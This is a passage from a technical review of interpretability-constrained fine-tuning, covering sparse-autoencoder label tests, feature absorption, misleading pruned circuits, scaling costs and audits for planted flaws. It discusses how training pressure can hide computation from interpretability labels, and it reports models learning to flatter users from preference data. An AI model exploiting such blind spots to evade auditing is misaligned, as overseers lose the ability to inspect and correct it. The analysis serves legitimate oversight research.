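It is hard to know what to block. Bhalla and colleagues predicted widespread changes well ($R^2 = 0.9$) by searching the preference data. Their search compares 814 groups of SAE features with 512 groups of examples, which gives more than 400,000 pairs to rank. A second version, which searches for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, predicted less well ($R^2 = 0.58$), partly because a group of such prompts often covers only about 0.1% of the data. It did find physics questions where the preferred answer flattered the user. One reply to a complaint about explanations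 of photons opened with "You're absolutely right to be frustrated". A person still had to look at that group and decide that the flattery was a problem.

A confined update would make unexpected learning easier to find, because an auditor could list every feature that training had changed, including those nobody suspected. Bhalla and colleagues could suppress goblins because they had put them in the data. OpenAI did not know to look for goblins in its own models, and did not trace them to a reward until a later model was already in training. A list of changed features might have exposed them sooner, if the dictionary had a correctly labeled feature for mythical creatures.

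## Checking that the readable parts mean what they say

A list of changed features helps an auditor only if the labels are right. If training strengthens a feature labelled "mythical creatures" that really responds to any capitalised noun, the auditor will look for changes involving mythical creatures and miss the real change. A description is faithful to the degree that it matches what the component does. Researchers can check whether the label predicts when the feature is active on new text, whether changing the feature has the effect the label implies, whether removing it undoes the learned behaviour, and whether a reviewer who sees only the readable change can predict what the model will do. Most of the published evidence concerns the first two checks.

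### Predicting when a feature is active

In the usual label test, a language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. A second model then uses only that description to sort 100 other passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Half of the 100 passages activate it, so guessing would score 0.5. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, features from a fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

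However, an SAE whose decoder directions had to stay close to random values averaged 0.88. Its encoder was free to learn, so a feature could respond to a real pattern in the text while its direction, which determines what the feature does when someone turns it up, remained nearly arbitrary. A high score on this test shows that the label describes the feature's inputs, but it is not evidence about the feature's effect on the model, which a confined update depends on.

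The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because most random passages have nothing to do with the label. Suppose a feature responds only to goblins but is labeled "mythical creatures". Few random passages mention any other mythical creature, so the label would score almost perfectly despite being too broad. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, rates success on unseen passages as only moderate evidence for a label. Its highest rating requires testing on near misses, such as passages about dragons and elves in this example.

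### Whether well-labelled dictionaries steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs to test whether label scores predict usefulness. The SAEs covered three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they ran the label test on 1,000 features, then steered with 100 of them and scored the results as *AxBench* does.

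They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau_b$, which is based on how often the SAE with the better label score in a pair also steers better. It is 1 if the rankings always agree, −1 if they always disagree and about 0 if they are unrelated. Over all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, $\tau_b$ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

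Some of that association comes from sparsity. Among SAEs with the same sparsity, the average coefficient was 0.165, and its confidence interval included zero. The association was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token ($\tau_b = 0.54$). At about 520 active features, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero. Noise probably weakens all these associations, since each steering score is based on only five test instructions per feature.

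A developer choosing a basis therefore has to measure performance separately from the label score, because accurate labels help an auditor but don't guarantee a model that works for users. Still, the coefficient is mildly good news about the legibility tax, since it would be negative if better labels generally meant worse control.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. They report that the association with label scores vanished after selection ($\tau_b = -0.07$) and conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the most effective features. That conclusion is too strong, because the −0.07 is the correlation between label scores and the percentage *improvement* from selection, and an SAE that already steers well has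 less room for a large percentage improvement. A relevant test would compare label scores with the final steering scores.

Successful editing does not prove that a dictionary's directions are meaningful either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test in which an edit must make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 and partly random ones scored 0.73. The researchers used training to choose which features to edit, and with tens of thousands available, even arbitrary directions were enough.

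### Removing a feature to undo what training taught

With an adapter such as FSRL, switching off every adjustment restores the original model exactly, so that test passes whether or not the labels are accurate. A more useful test is to remove one labelled group of features and check whether the labelled behaviour goes away. Ferrao and colleagues did this with their style group and their honesty and safety group, but they measured the preference loss and not the text, so the result doesn't show whether removing the style features made the model's prose plainer. Sun and colleagues came closer to this test with a classifier when they removed the concept "Overpriced" and checked whether the reviews whose predictions changed were about price.

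Removing a feature by replacing the activation with the SAE's edited copy also deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the result mixes the two effects. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding to the original activation only the difference that the edit makes, as FSRL does.

Even a clean edit can succeed for the wrong reason. The survey illustrates this with a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces $(2,0,1)$, so its output is 1, and input B produces $(0,0,0)$, so its output is 0. An experimenter suspects that the direction $(1,1,0)$ carries the answer and copies A's component along it into B. B becomes $(1,1,0)$ and its output rises to 1, as predicted. But A's output came from the third number, which the edit didn't change. The edit took information from the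 first number, which doesn't affect the output, and put it in the second, which is normally zero for both inputs.

A removal test can also miss a feature that the model uses. If the model has two routes to the same behaviour, removing a feature on one of them may change nothing.

### What a reviewer could predict from the change alone

For a company, the most useful test would have a reviewer who has not seen the model's answers read the change, then predict how the model now behaves or decide whether someone has planted a flaw in it. The experiments on FSRL, DSPA and Steerling-8B tested components rather than reviewers, and the nearest evidence isn't encouraging. The labels on FSRL's adjustments did not indicate the ornate prose that appeared after Ferrao and colleagues barred the style features, and a reader could hardly have guessed how badly GEPA's stray facts about honey and dolphins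 would hurt accuracy.

This test would not be hard to run. A developer could train 40 adapters, half of them with a planted flaw such as flattering users who mention their job, and ask reviewers to judge whether each one is flawed using only its list of changed features. A reviewer who guessed would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. Other reviewers should see the same lists with the labels shuffled between features. If they did just as well, perhaps because flawed adapters changed more features, the labels would not have helped the first group.

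### Four faults in SAE dictionaries

Some labels fail because the SAE has divided up the activation in a misleading way. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A second feature, specific to "short", had absorbed the information that the word starts with S. It points only weakly in the "starts with S" direction, but activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the general feature does on other words. Switching off this second feature impaired the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the feature's "starts with S" component.

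The pressure for sparsity causes absorption. The word "short" always begins with S, so the SAE can use its "short" feature alone, leave its "starts with S" feature off, and still reconstruct the activation. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it. In a confined update, a general flattery feature might stay at zero while a feature labelled "praise for source code" carried the flattery, so an auditor who searched for the general label would miss it.

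Splitting is a milder problem. In another Gemma-2-2B dictionary, one feature responds to words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another to words beginning with a capital "L". Both labels can be accurate, so splitting mostly means more work for the auditor, who has to find every piece. It also explains how a model can still learn something that was meant to be blocked. When Bhalla and colleagues blocked one feature for bold type, others remained.

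The third fault is unexplained error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, one fully trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B explained 85% of the variation in the activations, which leaves 15% unlabelled. FSRL passes this part through unchanged, so the list of adjustments is still complete, but the later layers respond to the labelled and unlabelled parts together.

A smaller error would not guarantee better features. In an artificial test, researchers built activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones, which matters here because odd behavior learned in fine-tuning may well depend on a rare feature.

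Finally, dictionaries differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Two auditors using different runs' dictionaries could describe the same update quite differently.

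*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The smaller dictionaries (16,384 features) or the smaller model may explain why the average match rate is so much higher.

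The unstable features were also less important. Many responded to fragments of words, and deleting them did less damage than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but apparently along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the features from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often and built new dictionaries from them. After brief further training, the new dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. Such a dictionary looks like a better basis for confined fine-tuning, though they did not test it for that.

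None of the four faults had a general solution by October 2026, when Lamsiyah and colleagues finished collecting studies for their survey. Newer designs arrange features in hierarchies or represent a concept with several directions at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat these designs as different assumptions about what there is to recover, and warn that better reconstruction doesn't establish better labels. An inactive feature doesn't show that its concept is absent, and a feature that recurs across runs may still have the wrong label. For a developer with one known behaviour to control, they recommend first trying directions taken straight from the activations. They consider an SAE more useful when someone needs a reusable vocabulary for finding things nobody expected, which is also the main argument for a confined update.

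### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Another way to make a network readable is to train it with most of its weights at zero, though this makes it somewhat less capable. Researchers then prune every part that a narrow task does not need, and the remainder, called a circuit, can be small enough to draw. Gao and colleagues introduced this approach in 2025, and Drori's replication confirmed that sparse models usually give smaller circuits than ordinary models do. But Turner, Wu and Batson note in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) that Drori also found that the circuits can be readable and still misrepresent the model's computation.

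Drori trained small models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. One check changed the pronoun task to a nonsense rule, with "is" as the right answer after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had never learned this rule, yet pruning produced a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time, using about 30 units compared with about 10 for the real task. Evidently, pruning can create a mechanism through the selection of parts to delete, even if the model never learned the task.

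Other checks compared a circuit with the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name to determine the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because its remaining units responded to nothing but names.

The clearest failure came from sentences with two people, where the pronoun had to match the first name. All the sentences used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences. Those circuits used the shortcut, and someone reading them would have concluded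 that the model did too.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. They are also a warning for anyone comparing methods of confined fine-tuning, because a search that rewards only small size and a good score may select a simple but false explanation. The explanation therefore needs testing on inputs where a shortcut would give a different answer.

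### Connections that look important but are not

Turner, Wu and Batson, at Anthropic, studied a related problem in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as direct connections between readable units (words and word pieces, positions, features and possible next tokens). The rewritten model reproduced the original exactly when it included an error term for what the features missed.

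In one of their examples, the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after the piece "IN". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. They call this connection an interference weight. The model squeezes many connections through a space with only 256 dimensions, so some connections appear as side effects of others.

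They therefore measured how much each connection changes the model's output, as well as its size. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. The connections with the very largest effects were all helpful, but tens of millions of helpful connections remained, far too many to read.

The direct evidence comes from only one tiny model, and measuring whether each connection helps took a lot of computation even there. Still, an auditor could easily make the same mistake with a confined update. Sorting the adjustments by size may put harmless ones at the top, so it is better to sort them by how much the output changes when each is removed.

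ACETYLCHOLINE also shows that an exact breakdown can be hard to interpret. The output is the sum of three paths, whose highest-scoring tokens were "Mrs", "ely" and "ATION". "E" had the highest total because it was the only continuation that all three paths scored fairly highly. A list of each path's highest-scoring token would be accurate but would not explain the answer.

### Whether training hides computation from the labels

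So far these faults need no pressure on the model to look readable. A more serious worry is that such pressure moves computation to places the labels don't reach. The best early example is SoLU, a change to the network's neurons that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed at Anthropic to make each neuron respond to one thing:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

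The function preserves a signal concentrated in one neuron and shrinks one spread over many. For example, $(4,0,0,0)$ stays almost the same, while $(1,1,1,1)$ becomes $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. The function therefore favors representing each concept with its own neuron.

On its own, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret but reduced performance as much as shrinking the model by 30–50% would. Adding a standard step called LayerNorm, which rescales the activations, removed almost all of the loss. In blind ratings, people could quickly find a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

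SoLU seemed to make neurons easier to interpret without reducing capability, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that LayerNorm was restoring signals spread across many neurons. SoLU shrinks such a signal, and LayerNorm enlarges it again if no single neuron is strongly active. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, its weaker activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blind, but hidden features would produce this pattern. The blind ratings would have missed it because they used only the strongest activations, and Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in that measure.

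*Interpretability isn't Free* quotes a LessWrong reply in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern called this extremely concerning. Gwern argued that the only thing more dangerous than an uninterpretable model is one that people wrongly believe they can interpret. Requiring networks to look readable might favour those that appear simple while the real computation happens elsewhere. Researchers could unintentionally make this worse by preferring methods that appear readable and lose no performance, if some of those methods succeed only because the check is too weak.

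The essay also argues that if a network does better by storing more concepts than it has neurons, giving each neuron a single meaning has to reduce performance unless the model grows. The argument is informal, and it applies less directly to SAEs, whose dictionaries have more features than the activation has dimensions. But it is a good reason to be suspicious of any report that a method has no legibility tax. Leakage in concept bottlenecks is a similar reason for suspicion, because a model can recover lost accuracy through concept scores that carry information beyond what their labels state.

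Confined updates have some protection that SoLU models lacked. Elhage and colleagues trained the whole network with SoLU in place, so training could rearrange the network's concepts around the constraint. FSRL freezes both the model and the dictionary, so training can't change a feature's direction. On any given text, the layers before the adapter also compute exactly what they did before fine-tuning. Each feature is therefore active in the same places, and the part of its label that describes where it is active stays as accurate as it was.

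Even accurate labels can give a misleading picture of what the adapter does. The adapter controls when and how far each feature moves, and the timing and size of those changes can carry information that no label describes. Several features together can also push the activation in a direction that none of their labels describes. FSRL's ornate prose may be an example.

An exact breakdown of the output offers a different protection because it shows how much the labelled parts leave out. In Steerling-8B, the unexplained remainder did not grow during instruction tuning, though that measure counts the unlabelled discovered concepts as explained. The protection also depends on how training treats the labels. In Madsen and colleagues' smaller model, the concepts fit their labels less well once pretraining phased out the true labels.

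Removal tests can expose a hidden route only if someone repeats them as training continues. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty would have looked successful after one pass through the data, but the misalignment later returned.

The label and steering tests also normally use a model before fine-tuning, with features at moderate strengths, while FSRL may push some features to extreme strengths. A feature that makes text a little more formal when turned up slightly may do something quite different at ten times that strength. The features that an adapter uses most therefore need testing again after training, at the strengths and in the combinations that training produced.

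## How the cost changes with model size and compute

Most of the confined fine-tuning experiments above used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and an AI company would care about models a hundred times larger. What looks like a small loss of capability at 2 billion parameters could shrink, persist or become unacceptable at that scale. The best evidence comes from Guide Labs, which trained models with and without a concept module at several sizes and concluded that this loss does not grow with scale. But its matched comparison covers only a tenfold range of compute and concerns pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

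### Offsets, multipliers and growing penalties

Let $F$ be the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and let $L_U(F)$ and $L_C(F)$ be the losses that the unconstrained and constrained models reach with it. Someone who calls the legibility tax "fixed" could mean either of two things:

$$L_C(F) = L_U(F) + \delta \qquad\text{or}\qquad L_C(F) = L_U(F/m).$$

The left-hand equation describes a fixed offset: the constrained model's loss is always higher by $\delta$. The right-hand equation describes a constant compute multiplier, so the constrained model always needs $m$ times as much compute to match the unconstrained one. If $m$ rises with $F$, the penalty from the constraint grows.

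A fixed gap in loss amounts to a growing compute penalty, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Suppose the unconstrained loss starts at 3.0 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) and falls in proportion to $F^{-0.06}$, while the constrained loss stays 0.1 nats higher. At first, the constrained model uses 1.7 times as much compute as an unconstrained model with the same loss. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the unconstrained loss is 1.98 and the ratio has risen to 2.3. A small constant gap in loss is therefore less reassuring than a constant compute multiplier.

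Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describe a simple way to tell these patterns apart. They fit the ratio of two losses as a power of compute:

$$\frac{L_C(F)}{L_U(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

The relative gap narrows with scale if $\Delta\beta$ is negative and widens if it is positive. If $\Delta\beta$ is zero, the ratio is constant, which for a pure power law is the same as a constant compute multiplier. They recommend interpreting $\Delta\beta$ only when it is statistically distinguishable from zero.

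Held and colleagues mainly used this to compare kinds of test text, and their results show that comparisons at a single model size can be misleading. They trained 255 models with between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs. For models trained on one of the three corpora, the loss on humanities questions was 21% worse than on science and mathematics questions at the smallest compute budget but only 4% worse at the largest. On another corpus, the smaller models predicted Nigerian English better than Singaporean English, but the order reversed at $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs.

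### Turning a loss gap into compute

If loss falls in proportion to $F^{-\beta}$, a model whose loss is higher by a fraction $g$ has a compute multiplier of

$$m = (1+g)^{1/\beta}.$$

Guide Labs measured $\beta = 0.06$ for ordinary models that predict the next token, which gives these values:

| Higher loss | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 |
| 2% | 1.39 |
| 5% | 2.25 |
| 10% | 4.9 |
| 15% | 10.3 |

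A 5% gap can look trivial on a graph, yet closing it would cost more than a second training run.

The conversion holds only near the compute budgets where the slope was measured. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and the curve flattens as it approaches a floor called the irreducible loss. For example, suppose the floor is 1.857 nats and the slope is 0.06 where the loss is 2.7. A 1% gap in loss there is equivalent to 18% more compute, as in the table. Where the loss is 2.0, the same gap is equivalent to about doubling the compute.

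Held and colleagues found that accuracy follows loss along an S-shaped curve, so the number of benchmark points a loss gap represents depends on where it falls on the curve, and is largest in the steep middle part. The test format also matters. When they calculated loss on MMLU from the answer's letter alone, scale explained 28% of the variation, compared with 61% when they used the letter and the full text of the option. The best accuracy barely changed. The second format is probably better for fitting a trend to a benchmark.

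### Testing the claim of a fixed cost

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two were ordinary networks, a next-token predictor and a diffusion model, and the other two added the concept module from Steerling-8B. For each family, they chose four compute budgets and trained four to six model sizes at each. They fitted a curve to the results at each budget to estimate the best achievable loss, then fitted a power law to the four estimates.

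They conclude that the models with concepts have "the same slope and a small constant gap", as Madsen and colleagues put it in the summary they published with the paper. They plot the best losses but don't list the gap at any budget, so "small" has no number attached to it. Their fitted values do not show the same slope:

| Model family | Exponent of loss | Fitted floor, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
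| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In both pairs of models, loss falls faster with the concept module than without it, and the difference exceeds the stated uncertainty. For the next-token models, $\Delta\beta$ is −0.010, which means that the loss of the model with the concept module, relative to the ordinary model's, falls by 2.3% for every tenfold increase in compute. For the diffusion models, it falls by 4.3%. If a next-token model with the concept module started with a loss 5% higher than the ordinary model's, it would match the ordinary model after about 130 times more compute and then overtake it.

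That is hard to believe, and so is the fall in the floor, the loss achievable with unlimited compute. The concept module passes on the same activation it receives, so an ordinary network could in principle learn the same weights and make the same predictions without it. The constraint therefore can't lower the floor. The wide intervals suggest a simpler explanation, that four budgets per family are too few to locate it.

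The range of compute is also narrower than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The ordinary models used between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs, and the models with concepts used between $10^{19}$ and $3.09 \times 10^{20}$. The two ranges overlap only from $10^{19}$ to about $10^{20}$, where three budgets match or nearly match. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, 760 times the largest budget for an ordinary model, and has no unconstrained counterpart.

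### Why the smallest models look worst

Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to their smallest models. The concept library has the same 33,732 known concepts at every model size, so the concept module takes up a larger share of a small model. It holds 89% of the parameters when the rest of the network has about 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts therefore perform unusually badly, which makes the improvement from scaling up look steeper.

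Their compute formula supports this explanation. The table below uses it to calculate how much compute the module adds per token, and the last column converts this into loss using the exponent of 0.06.

| Network without the module | Module's share of parameters | Extra compute per token | Equivalent rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 191% | 6.6% |
| 200 million | 38% | 31% | 1.6% |
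| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 8 billion | 4% | about 3% | 0.2% |

This part of the tax comes from arithmetic alone and nearly disappears by 8 billion parameters, which is good evidence that running the module would add very little to a large model's compute. The rest comes from training the network both to predict text and to satisfy the concept losses, and these experiments do not show how that part changes beyond $10^{20}$ FLOPs.

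The overhead shrinks only if the library stays the same size while the network grows. A more capable model knows about more things, so a company might want a library with more concepts for it. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million features. By the same formula, scoring 16 million known concepts would take about 14 times as much compute as the rest of an 8-billion-parameter model. A more efficient way of scoring could reduce this. Madsen and colleagues project that the overhead of their current library will fall below 1% on a frontier model, but the overhead of a larger library may not.

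### A stricter bottleneck has no scaling law

The study scaled only a mild form of the constraint, in which the remainder lets the network keep any information that the concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues tried a strict version, without the remainder, at only one size. They decided to keep the remainder because capability fell without it, and partly because they did not know how the loss would compound at larger scale.

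In an earlier paper from the same company, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) reported a more encouraging result. They described a concept module with no remainder and called its cost a "fixed tax". They trained three sizes of next-token model and three of diffusion model, each with and without the module. The two models in each pair had nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks throughout training, and the fitted scaling lines were almost parallel.

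Compression, rather than strictness itself, may explain why a strict bottleneck seemed to reduce capability very little in one set of experiments but substantially in the other. In the later test, the discovered concepts shared a compressed matrix of rank 256, while the activation had 2,304 dimensions. Without a remainder, the discovered concepts could supply only 256 directions of change, and the named concepts had to supply everything else. Training the strict version with an uncompressed matrix, at three or more model sizes, would settle whether compression caused the larger drop.

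### What the 0.11-nat figure measures

Madsen and colleagues used their small models with concepts to forecast a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats is forecast error, not the legibility tax, because both losses are for a model with concepts.

The forecast is useful for planning a training run, but it is too coarse to rule out a substantial drop in capability. Its error of 0.11 nats is about 4% of the loss, equivalent to a roughly twofold difference in compute. The choice of formula matters even more, since a plain power law fitted to the same small models predicted a loss of 2.25, an error of 0.47. Steerling-8B was also trained on a different mixture of data from the small models, which could have made the error larger or smaller.

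Diffusion models add another complication, because researchers can only estimate their loss, and the estimate depends on the method. Madsen and colleagues compared four methods on the same ordinary diffusion models and got exponents relating loss to compute that ranged from −0.039 to −0.071. A 1% gap in loss would correspond to 29% more compute with the first exponent and 15% with the second. Comparing two models by the same method is still fair, but a developer should be careful about converting a gap between diffusion models into compute.

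The best model size for a given compute budget is uncertain too. For the diffusion family with concepts, an appendix gives the exponent relating best size to compute as 0.686 in the text and 0.503 in the table. Extrapolating from the largest small-scale budget to Steerling-8B's multiplies the best size by 44 with the first exponent and by 16 with the second.

### Whether larger models are easier to read

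Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts became more meaningful as the model grew. In the small models, more compute improved concept detection, the separation of known from discovered concepts, the concepts' share of the output and their match with their labels. A constant capability cost would be less attractive if the concepts had become less meaningful with scale.

Detection and separation improved mainly with the number of parameters, while the match between concepts and labels improved mainly with the amount of training text. No single split of a compute budget between model size and training text was therefore best for every measure. A developer who cared most about accurate labels would train a smaller model on more text than is best for capability, and would lose a little performance as a result.

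Fits based on compute alone predicted that concepts would supply 91.5% of Steerling-8B's output and that the match with labels would score 3.87 out of 5. The actual figures before instruction tuning were slightly lower, at 87.6% and 3.77. The overlap between known and discovered concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. This was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a more detailed fit, which used parameters and training text separately and described the small models better.

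### Training with most weights at zero

The weight-sparse models behind Drori's circuits are readable, but they take much more compute to train. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to trace.

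Across 20 simple tasks, the pruned circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark needed only nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied that information to the end of the string.

With the total number of weights held constant, setting more of them to zero made the model less capable but easier to read, with higher loss and smaller circuits. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights had both lower loss and smaller circuits, because there were more possible places for its connections. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

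The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. With the exponent of 0.06, a sparse model given the same compute as an ordinary one would have a loss 32% to 51% higher. This conversion is rough because the exponent comes from models trained on general text, while the sparse models were trained only on code. Gao and colleagues give only a range for the multiplier, which doesn't show whether it grows with scale.

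Much of the waste comes from hardware. Graphics chips multiply large, regular blocks of numbers quickly, but nonzero weights scattered at random don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on regular blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. A developer can therefore either use the fast circuits and mostly multiply zeros, or use the slow ones. Training also wastes compute because the method calculates updates for all the weights, including those it then sets to zero.

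Better software could reduce the multiplier, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as ordinary ones, even on specialised chips, because routing each weight separately takes extra space. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

Their alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two sets of activations. In one test, they changed a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on Python punctuation, had a weaker effect. They suggest using this method only for a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as refusal or deception, which would avoid the full multiplier.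 Both tests used hand-chosen edits, so they do not show how well fine-tuning through a bridge would work.

### Passing activations through an SAE

In the 2024 GPT-4 experiment, SAE reconstructions left the model predicting text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. That is a compute multiplier of 10, or a loss about 15% higher by the conversion above, which is a very large increase for a single layer. More recent work has reduced the damage on smaller models by changing the model to suit the SAE.

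Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a frozen SAE into a model and trained LoRA weights around it to bring the model's predictions as close as possible to its original ones. On Gemma-2 models, this closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss between the model with the SAE and the original model, using only 15 million tokens. The remaining gaps were between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. At a loss of 2.5 nats, a gap of 0.01 nats is equivalent to about 7% more compute, and a gap of 0.17 nats to about three times as much compute.

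Chen and colleagues also compared their method with training the SAE itself to preserve the model's predictions. On Gemma-2-2B, their method reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while training the SAE took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, their method was faster at first, but training the SAE eventually reached a slightly lower loss.

One study tested an adaptation method on three sizes of Gemma-2, up to 27 billion parameters, using SAEs with about 16,000 features and similar sparsity. The method closed a larger share of the performance gap caused by the SAE on larger models. This is encouraging, but the researchers suggest that it may be because larger models had a larger gap to begin with. If so, an SAE of fixed size damages a larger model more, and the adaptation only partly compensates. The relative capability loss from Guide Labs' fixed library shrank with scale, but its remainder supplied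 anything the concepts missed. Without such a remainder, a fixed dictionary could well cause a greater loss as models grow.

The cost also rises steeply with the number of layers:

| SAEs inserted in Llama-3.1-8B | Loss before adaptation | Loss after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |

Before adaptation, the model with seven SAEs could hardly predict text. Larger models usually have more layers, so a method that replaced the activation at every layer would probably reduce their capability more.

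Adaptation solves this problem by changing the weights in a way that people can't read, so a developer who wanted a confined update would have to adapt the model first, treat the adapted version as the starting model, and then train through the features. When Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, each feature still activated on the same text as before. But its effect on the output may have changed, so the developer would need to repeat any tests of turning the feature up or down.

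### What carries over to fine-tuning

Guide Labs' curves, the sparse models and the SAE results all concern how well a model predicts general text. Confined fine-tuning is easier because it starts from a model that already has most of the abilities it needs. Only some of these capability losses therefore apply to it.

At any model size, FSRL and other adapters that add back what the SAE missed avoid the capability loss caused by replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction. A method that sent the whole activation through the features would still have that loss.

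The extra computation continues after training because the concept module or adapter still runs on every token. If the dictionary stays the same size, this computation becomes a smaller share of the total as the model grows. A fair test of the effect of model size would have to control for dictionary size, which differed fourfold between FSRL's two models.

The exponent of 0.06 describes how loss on ordinary text falls with pretraining compute. It does not apply to FSRL's preference loss, which measures something else and falls at its own rate, so putting FSRL's 0.39 gap in preference loss on Gemma-2-2B into the formula would give a meaningless number. A developer needs a separate curve of loss against compute for each fine-tuning objective.

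Keeping an update small may sacrifice less capability as base models improve, since Gröger and colleagues' constant vectors caught up with LoRA as OLMo-2-7B's pretraining progressed. Larger models trained on more text should have more abilities for a small update to bring out.

The capability lost by using the readable basis may instead grow with model size. On the *AxBench* concepts, the gap between a labelled SAE feature and the best single opaque direction was 0.46 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.70 on Gemma-2-9B. Steering with one feature is very different from training with thousands, so this is only a hint that opaque methods benefit more from scale.

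FSRL's results cover only two model sizes, too few to establish a trend. A fixed offset, a constant multiplier and a growing penalty would all fit two points equally well.

A useful experiment would train the same adapter on the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, which all have public SAEs, and compare it at each size with full fine-tuning and a matched opaque adapter. It would do this once with dictionaries of equal width and once with dictionaries that grow with the model. If the capability loss grew with model size only when dictionary width was fixed, the remedy would be a larger dictionary, which would give the auditor more features to read.

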